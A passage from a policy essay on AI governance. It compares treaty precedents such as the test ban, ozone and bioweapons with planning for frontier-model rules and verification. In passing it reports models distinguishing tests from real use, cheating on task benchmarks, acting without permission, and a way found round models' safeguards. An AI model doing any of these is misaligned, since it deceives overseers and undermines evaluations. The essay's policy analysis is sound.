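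If the chip controls make joint restraint worth only 1.5 to China in this model, because it would be agreeing to stay in second place, the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating rises from 33% to 83%. Anthropic argues instead that China is most likely to engage on safety if America has secured its advantage in computing power. That could also be right, because the controls make racing less attractive to China too. If they cut T to 2 and P to 0.5, the required rate falls back to 33%. The disagreement is about whether the controls reduce China's payoff from restraint more than its payoff from racing, and nobody outside the Chinese government can measure that.

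### Laws passed without a treaty

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all passed AI laws without any assurance about China. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei describes, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, has been binding in the EU since August 2025. Amodei's essay doesn't mention Europe.

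Supporters of the competition argument can reply that none of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. Developers have to test, document and report, and in Illinois they will also have to undergo audits. The EU comes closest to limiting development, because the Commission can order a model withdrawn from the European market.

The lack of such caps is consistent with the competition argument, but legislators may instead have thought the evidence of danger too weak. Members of Congress raised that objection to California's stricter bill in 2024.

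Legislators also have a partial substitute for a treaty. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies, so European developers aren't at a disadvantage to foreign rivals in the EU. This substitute doesn't work for a limit on training, because a foreign company can keep a model for its own use and never sell it in Europe.

The example rule delays a release by a few weeks and does not restrict training, so a legislature could adopt the domestic part without waiting for other countries. Some of Amodei's later ideas would be harder for one country to adopt alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A country that enforced such a limit by itself would risk getting the payoff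 of 0 in the table.

### The Council of Europe's Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, already commits its parties to a shared definition of AI and requires them to legislate. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU.

Article 2 of the treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", that may influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Act's definition is nearly identical, but the EU didn't take it from the treaty. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, note that the two texts reached their final form almost simultaneously in summer 2024. Both follow a non-binding recommendation by the OECD, an organisation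 of mostly rich countries. The definition helps to settle whether a law on AI applies. It is too broad for the example rule, because it covers a program that screens loan applications as well as GPT-6 Astra.

Each party must "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures to put the Convention into effect. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain, and each party needs an effective oversight mechanism. Parties must also ensure that someone assesses the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. Article 16 requires testing, "where appropriate", before first use and after significant changes. This is close to the first half of the example rule, but it sets no threshold, specifies no test and gives other states no way to check.

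The Council of Europe has also produced an optional method for the assessments, called HUDERIA. The assessor first decides from the context whether a system needs a full assessment, then consults the people it might affect. The assessor then rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and writes a plan for reducing it. The method suits a program that allocates welfare payments better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

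The Convention has large exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also doesn't cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, a party can either apply the Convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". According to Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a Dutch government record, the EU will apply the duties through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

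In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) thinks these exemptions will probably limit the treaty's effect, but considers its flexible, technology-neutral principles a strength. Lawyers at Doughty Street Chambers in London add that its language mostly encourages governments to act and creates few precise legal rights.

By June 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States but not China, so the treaty gives neither country any assurance about the other. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that no one else had done so by September. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month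 wait. If the four remaining ratifications came on 15 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

So far the Convention seems to have changed little in domestic law. The EU could ratify it because the AI Act already existed, so in this case regulation supplied the treaty's content. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and don't yet have to pass any laws. Signing still has some legal effect, since signatories must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

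### Definitions that age badly

One objection to shared definitions is that international bodies settle on weak ones and then can't change them. For example, the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not content such as text and images, and it assumed that humans define a system's objectives. The OECD corrected both points in November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT became public. If the 2019 wording had been in the Convention, every party would have had to accept the correction before it took effect.

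Domestic legislators have the same problem, however. Lawfare makes this criticism of American bills, whose definitions may not fit later models, and the EU has kept its compute threshold since 2023 despite requests to update it. The better reply is that a treaty can fix the purpose and the broad category and leave the numbers to an annex that a technical body revises, much as the ozone treaty's expert panels inform changes to its controls. For the example rule, the main text would use the term "frontier model", and the annex would contain the compute figure and the reference score for cyber capability. This works only if the parties let the annex change without a new ratification.

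### Support for research

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. It reviews published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, without recommending particular laws. It reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

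It has had some indirect influence on law. California's expert report on frontier AI drew on the 2025 edition, and the state legislature cited the expert report in SB 53. This shows that legislators can use the evidence, but not that they would have voted differently without it.

The United Nations now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel also found more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide, and that people rarely test whether they work. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous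 potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

That last finding is the best argument for the panel. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, so a country without its own experts can consult an assessment that neither the US government nor an AI company wrote. Trust is a problem in these negotiations. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, told the interviewer Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries suspected "safety" was a way to deny them access to AI.

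Such breadth can also make the panel's findings too cautious. Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Evidence of a new danger may take a year or more to reach that standard, and the next annual report is due only in May 2027. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which would help if it can publish them before a consensus forms. So far the panel has mainly produced a common starting point for discussion, and the Geneva meeting had no power to make law.

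Both bodies review existing research. They can't order a company to hand over data, and they don't pay for new experiments. The joint tests run by national institutes produce more shared data.

Unofficial talks have had more visible results. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* describes "Track Two" meetings, in which academics and former officials from the United States and China speak more freely than diplomats can. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, says participants used them to discuss ideas for resuming military talks, which the two presidents agreed to restart in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says years of such meetings made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are participants judging their own work, and the governments might have reached the same agreements anyway.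 Scott Kennedy, who takes part in similar talks, says they can help prepare for official agreements but can't replace political leadership.

Research on checking compliance with an agreement needs funding for hardware and for people to test the hardware by attacking it. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Companies have little reason of their own to build such tools before states agree on a limit.

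Amodei took the name of his September plan from the letter, and OpenAI promised to match his commitment to embedded evaluators. By November Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators. This could help research a great deal, because an embedded team could follow a model through training, whereas METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face breach. But this is a change in company practice, made without a treaty, and a company can reverse it. The letter's request for government backing has had less visible success. In Amodo's account of the verification pilots, only the red team has government funding.

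An agreement on the example rule could fill that gap with a research clause: *Each party will spend an agreed sum every year on tools for checking this rule, share its test methods and anonymised incident data, and support a joint technical panel that may propose changes to the annex.* The United States and China could accept this clause before they accept any limit, perhaps as an addition to their incident channel, because funding experiments does not require either country to hold back its developers. The clause will have failed if, after two years, the money has paid only for annual reports and no laboratory has tested a new tool.

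## How the dependencies worked out in earlier treaties

In the 1960s the United States spent heavily on seismology because diplomats negotiating a ban on nuclear tests had no reliable way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Negotiations on the ozone layer, biological weapons and autonomous weapons also depended on technical work and domestic law. Only the ozone talks produced a treaty that governments kept strengthening.

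| Subject | What came first | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | An expert report on monitoring | Data on underground explosions | A partial ban in 1963; a full ban in 1996 that is not in force |
| Ozone layer | Evidence that certain chemicals destroy ozone | Certainty about the damage; ready substitutes | Modest limits in 1987, later much stricter |
| Biological weapons | A legal ban | Any system for checking it | A secret Soviet programme; failed talks on verification |
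| Autonomous weapons | Concern about the laws of war | A shared definition until 2026; agreement that new law is needed | Two more years of talks |

### Nuclear tests: a network designed from one explosion

Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a long deadlock after the Second World War. The United States wanted a working system of controls before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. In 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, but he accepted.

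Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* lists the equipment they specified, which included seismographs, underwater microphones and aircraft to collect radioactive debris. The experts judged that the network could correctly identify as earthquakes about 90% of those as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the others. But the experts had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

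The United States set off seven more underground explosions that October, and five of them produced strong seismic signals. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how officials received the results on 30 December. The signals were only about 60% as large as Rainier had led the experts to expect. The first movement of the ground was also weaker at long distances, which made it harder to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion first pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. American seismologists concluded that the experts' claims about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

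When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new data meant. They fitted different formulas to the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M:

*American: M = 3.65 + log Y*

*Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y*

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but give different magnitudes for small explosions. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65 in the first and 4.2 in the second. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changes the estimate of how many earthquakes a year are at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The American scientists estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and some stations with low readings. They also rejected the American data because the seismographs differed from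 the model specified in 1958. The head of the American delegation replied that no existing instrument met that specification.

They also disagreed about how easily a country could cheat by hiding a test. American scientists theorized that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could shrink its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity might make the signal bigger. In 1966 the United States tested the idea in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the signal shrank by a factor of about 70.

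The diplomats agreed to leave underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each state used its own instruments to watch the others. American officials had considered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in December 1958, but their science advisers warned that it would deal with public fear of fallout and probably do little to slow weapon development. The advisers were right, as the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty, all underground, than before it.

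The disputes led to better science. An American research programme called Vela Uniform paid for about 120 standard seismic stations in some 60 countries, and their records later helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics. But measurement problems continued. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the US government alleged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. American estimates relied partly on experience in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the main Soviet test site does, so Soviet tests could look bigger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site.

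From 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts, meeting under the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, worked on an international network to detect nuclear tests. It ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, so governments had a tested design when they negotiated a full test ban in the mid-1990s. The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. In October 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which yielded less than a kiloton.

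The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already send data, but no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

### Whether the demand for perfect monitoring delayed a ban

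Some arms control scholars think engineers helped delay the full ban. In their view, the engineers tried to build a more reliable monitoring system than governments needed, and opponents cited every remaining flaw as a reason not to sign.

The early talks give this some support. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a full ban, wanted a treaty to prohibit only tests that the monitoring system could both detect and identify. Under that principle, any new doubt about monitoring was a reason to ban fewer tests. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, suggested the work on hiding explosions in cavities. Albert Latter, one of the main contributors to that work, had written a book with Teller that argued against a test ban.

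But Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, also defended the cavity theory in 1959, and the later experiment showed that the danger was real, though smaller than predicted. The scientists offered remedies as well as objections. Eisenhower's advisers suggested raising the number of seismographs at each post from 10 to 100, which might make signals three times clearer against the background noise. Not every sceptic demanded perfect controls. At the December meeting, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight the controls had to be. John Irwin of the Defense Department, which also opposed a ban, replied that random inspections would protect the country fairly well.

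Events after 1996 are stronger evidence against the claim. Monitoring had improved greatly, yet the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents still raised doubts about verification, but they also argued that the United States might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable, and better seismographs could not resolve that concern. Doubts about monitoring probably explain much of why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but they are a poor explanation for why the 1996 treaty is still not in force.

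Herter's question should have come before the scientists met. A government that has never said how much certainty it needs can always ask for more. Negotiators working on the example rule should therefore agree on a required detection rate before they commission the equipment.

They could also copy the Group of Scientific Experts by running joint trials before there is a treaty. But they can't spend twenty years on the trials, because the computation needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much now as it did in 1958. Monitoring AI also needs more cooperation than monitoring nuclear tests, because a training run sends no signal across borders comparable to an explosion's seismic waves.

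### Ozone: limits that could change

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The first limits were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also had to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. The protocol counted consumption by a simple sum:

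*consumption = production + imports − exports*

The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. A tonne of CFC-12 counted as 1, for example, and a tonne of halon 1301 as 10.

The protocol required governments to review these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports by expert panels. Some panels assess the state of the ozone layer and the effects of its loss, while another examines which substitutes work and what they cost. If a chemical is doing more damage than expected, governments can therefore also learn how soon industry could manage without it.

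Governments can then tighten the limit on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The tighter limits took effect in March 1991, but the amendment needed ratifications and didn't take effect until August 1992.

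CFC-12, a common refrigerant, shows how a finding became national law.

| Date | Step | Limit in industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments sign the protocol | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| June 1990 | They tighten it in London | Zero from 2000 |
| November 1990 | The US Congress amends the Clean Air Act | Zero from 2000, in US law |
| Late 1991 | The panels report ozone loss over temperate regions in spring and summer, and faster progress on substitutes | No change yet |
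| November 1992 | Governments tighten the limit in Copenhagen | Zero from 1996 |
| December 1993 | The US Environmental Protection Agency issues a rule | Zero from 1996, in US law |

The last step needed no new statute, because the 1990 act told the agency to speed up the American timetable whenever the protocol's became faster. A few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, kept an exemption. President George H. W. Bush had already announced in February 1992 that American production would largely stop by the end of 1995, so the treaty wasn't the only cause of the change. For the United States, the Copenhagen decision mainly ensured that competitors would face the same date.

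In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that decisions the treaty's parties had later made about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that judges could enforce. A legislature that wants changes to an AI treaty's annex to apply domestically should therefore instruct its regulator to adopt them, as Congress did for the CFC timetable.

The example rule could use the same division. The parties would update the figures in its annex by decision, but adding a new danger, such as help with biological weapons, would require ratification. A state might refuse to join on those terms, since it could later be bound by a figure it had opposed. The ozone treaty had unusual advantages in overcoming such fears. A few large firms made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries with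 the cost. Developers of frontier models have no safer product to sell in place of capability.

Scientists can also check compliance with the ozone treaty without access to factories, by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it would have if everyone were obeying the ban. They later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where evidence from every country collects.

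### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of those members, expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

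Governments did not study how to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons until twenty years after agreeing to it. Between March 1992 and September 1993, a group of experts known as VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews and sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could be useful. In 1995, negotiators began work on a protocol that would include declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches.

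Negotiators had a nearly complete text of a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention by the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected it, saying that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put defence and business secrets at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The convention's review conference broke up without a result, and the protocol talks never resumed.

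| Obstacle | Kind | Could research have reduced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment | Technical | Partly, through better sampling |
| A small culture can grow into a stockpile within weeks | Technical | Very little, since counting stocks proves almost nothing |
| Drug companies feared that inspectors would take trade secrets | Commercial | Partly, through inspections that reveal less |
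| Some states wanted an end to export controls against treaty members | Political | No |
| The United States thought the benefit too small for the risk | Political judgement of technical evidence | Only if the government was open to new evidence |

The technical obstacles were serious, and the American claim that a careful cheat could evade the protocol was plausible. But America's European allies faced the same obstacles and were still willing to finish the negotiation. The collapse therefore depended on Washington's judgment that the protocol might create false confidence, when it could have accepted a weak check as better than none.

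AI models pose some of the same problems as germs. The same model can help defenders and attackers, and copying a model file is even easier than growing a culture. But inspectors can count the advanced chips that frontier models need, whereas a biological weapons programme can manage with ordinary laboratory equipment. The Sverdlovsk experience suggests that an AI treaty without inspections should at least give each party a right to ask for records after a suspicious incident, and not leave the response to a body in which the suspected party has a veto.

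### Autonomous weapons: agreement on a definition but not on a treaty

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human operator. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the UN's work on them grew out of a human rights report in 2013. The following year the work moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's members set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

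For years the governments could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons systems. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve definitions by states and international organisations. One question for any definition is whether a drone counts as autonomous if it patrols an area, picks out tanks by their shape and attacks them while an operator watches and can call it back.

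| Definition | Key condition | Does it cover the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| France, 2016 | Has no link at all to the military chain of command | No |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Humans cannot stop the attack after launch | No |
| China, 2018 | Nobody can stop it, and it learns beyond human expectations, among other conditions | No |
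| United Kingdom, 2018 | Understands "higher-level intent" | No |
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Yes |

A state could therefore support a ban under its own definition and keep building the drone. France said openly that the weapons it had defined did not yet exist. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a UN research institute's warning that supporters and opponents would look for definitions that served their interests.

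The draft in the last row comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the expert group revised as it went along. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limiting a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. It had no inspectors, so each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu considered it likely that the group would fail to reach consensus.

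It succeeded on 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. Reaching agreement meant weakening the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained of important deletions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. The deletions matter for research because engineers can build tests for predictability and reliability, and the text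 now gives them less reason to do so.

The agreed definition did not lead to a treaty negotiation. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators then argued for hours over a few words.

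The last few rounds of UN talks on autonomous weapons give little reason to expect a binding treaty from them. One is still possible, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A review conference in December 2021 also sent the question back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. The convention decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

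In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties that supported negotiations, a majority of the convention's 128. Under the ozone treaty's two-thirds rule, 86 votes would be enough if every party voted, and the roughly 100 countries that Business Standard mentions might have supplied them. But Russia and the United States could still have rejected the result, because each new protocol to the convention binds only the states that join it. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

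A treaty on the example rule would miss most frontier developers if the United States or China did not join. Negotiators should test any proposed definition on real models before agreeing to it, because a government's signature means very little if the definition it supports covers none of its own companies' models.

### Patterns in more than one case

Weak technical preparation left serious gaps in two of the four cases. Negotiators dropped underground tests from the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on how to detect them, and the biological weapons ban had no means of checking compliance. Standing technical groups helped by giving negotiators tested equipment for the 1996 test ban and regular estimates of what industry could achieve for the ozone treaty. Expert groups helped less with biological weapons, where governments disagreed about whether they wanted binding checks, and with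 autonomous weapons, where they disagreed about whether they wanted new law at all.

In the most common pattern, technical agreement did not lead to political agreement. Governments had a proven monitoring network for the 1996 test ban and a definition of autonomous weapons in 2026, but important states still withheld their support. The biological weapons talks fit this pattern less closely, because experts had found useful measures but no complete solution. In all three cases, rules that let one or a few states block the result made political agreement harder.

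Opponents used imperfect verification as an argument against both the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons protocol. The narrower claim, that engineers caused delay by pursuing perfection, applies only to the test ban and explains little of what happened there.

The ozone treaty is the only one of these cases in which governments repeatedly tightened limits without fresh ratification. Some shipping treaties have a similar procedure, in which technical changes take effect unless enough states object, but neither the ozone treaty nor the shipping treaties involved a technology that rival armies wanted. The evidence that doubts raised in treaty talks can lead a government to fund a large research programme also comes from one case, American seismology. The United States had a military reason to fund that work whether or not it ever signed a ban, which was to find out what the Soviet Union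 was testing.

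## Choosing what to build first and keeping it current

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market before it had any standard for judging them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, and the company shut both models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says the order came a day after Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

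The government had found a legal power but had no test to go with it. A drafter can look for gaps like this in advance.

### Finding the missing input

1. Write the rule in one sentence.
2. List what it needs from research, domestic law and agreements between states, and name an institution that could supply each item.
3. Estimate how long each item will take, and note which others cannot start or finish without it.
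4. Begin with the slowest item that holds up the rest.

Engineers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. Speeding up a task off this path doesn't make the project finish sooner.

The second step is to name the institutions involved, because an input can exist in the wrong one. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience in government of testing frontier models but cannot stop a release. The security agencies have more authority but are less able to test models. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Beijing.

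For the third step, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges an early start on tools that need "serial time". Their stages have to follow one another, so a bigger budget later will not remove the waits between them. For example, engineers have to build a tamper-proof server case before a red team can attack it, and the red team has to find its weaknesses before the engineers can fix them.

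Applied to the example rule, the procedure gives something like this:

| Input | Supplied by | Rough time | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for counting compute; reference cyber score | Research | 6 months | Nothing |
| Cyber test on defended networks | Research | 12 months | Access to models |
| Statute with a testing duty and a power to halt releases | Regulation | 24 months | A draft definition |
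| Enough qualified testers | Research and regulation | 12 months | The written test |
| Working arrangements for incident notices | Agreement between states | 12–24 months | Domestic reporting, if the notices are to be reliable |
| Tools to check which model a foreign site is running | Research | 60 months | Money and sites for trials |
| Treaty with inspection rights | Agreement between states | 24 months | A required detection rate and tools that can reach it |

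Three of these times have some outside support. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, allows six months for setting hazard levels. According to the Asia Society briefing, a US–China arrangement of technical channels and confidence-building measures would take at least one to two years. The 60-month figure comes from Harack and colleagues' judgement about regulating computation in data centres. The other times are assumptions, which a drafter should replace with local figures.

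The first four items would take 54 months if governments completed them one after another. If legislators begin once the definition is ready, while researchers write the test and train testers, the domestic half takes 30 months. The international half takes 84 months if negotiators wait for finished verification tools, and 60 if they negotiate during the last two years of the tools' development. Verification tools are therefore the first thing to fund, but the domestic half doesn't depend on them, so legislatures have no reason to wait.

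Within the domestic half, the definition and the test come first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* agrees, arguing that without standards regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that a panel of scholars saw the lack of evaluation tools, rather than geopolitics, as the main constraint on global AI rules. The panel's view fits the first four rows better than the last one, where a government may refuse inspectors however good their tools are.

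Rushing the tests is also risky. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, Khan (2026) argues that the real hazard is the order of steps, because the necessary tests and definitions do not yet exist and the government would build them with the companies they are meant to measure. An agency short of time will rely on those companies even more.

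### How far models move while legislators work

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024, its duties on providers of those models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Going from proposal to enforcement took about 63 months, 24 of them after the Act became law.

Legislatures can begin faster than that. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how members of the US House turned part of a discussion draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks. But a bill still has to pass, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

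California may be quicker. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect the day the governor signed it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

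If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is

*growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)*

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. UK AISI used METR's data on software tasks to estimate a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

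| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, to set hazard levels | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 13 months, from December 2026 to January 2028 | 9.5-fold | 6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 24 months, a two-year legislative process | 64-fold | 28-fold | 11-fold |
| 63 months, the EU AI Act | 55,000-fold | 6,200-fold | 512-fold |

If a model can complete a task that takes a skilled person one eight-hour day, an 11-fold increase over two years would bring that to about two working weeks, and a 64-fold increase to about three months. The first figure in the last row would turn one day into more than 200 years of work. That result is mainly a reason not to extrapolate a four-month doubling time over five years.

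The measurements also have limits over shorter periods. They come mostly from software and cyber tasks that a computer can grade, and many jobs are less clearly defined. A model that succeeds 50% or even 80% of the time is too unreliable for much of the work employers want done. The tests include few very long tasks, and the results depend heavily on the scoring rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure instead of discarding those attempts changes the result by the equivalent of 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table, and almost 19 months at the slowest.

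A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. The harm it does also depends on who can use it, whether it tends to act without permission and how well its targets defend themselves, and defenders get better models too. The growth rate does give drafters a rough idea of which parts of a rule will go out of date. A fixed token budget for testing may be outdated within a year, for example, while a duty to test before release may last for decades.

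### Where to begin

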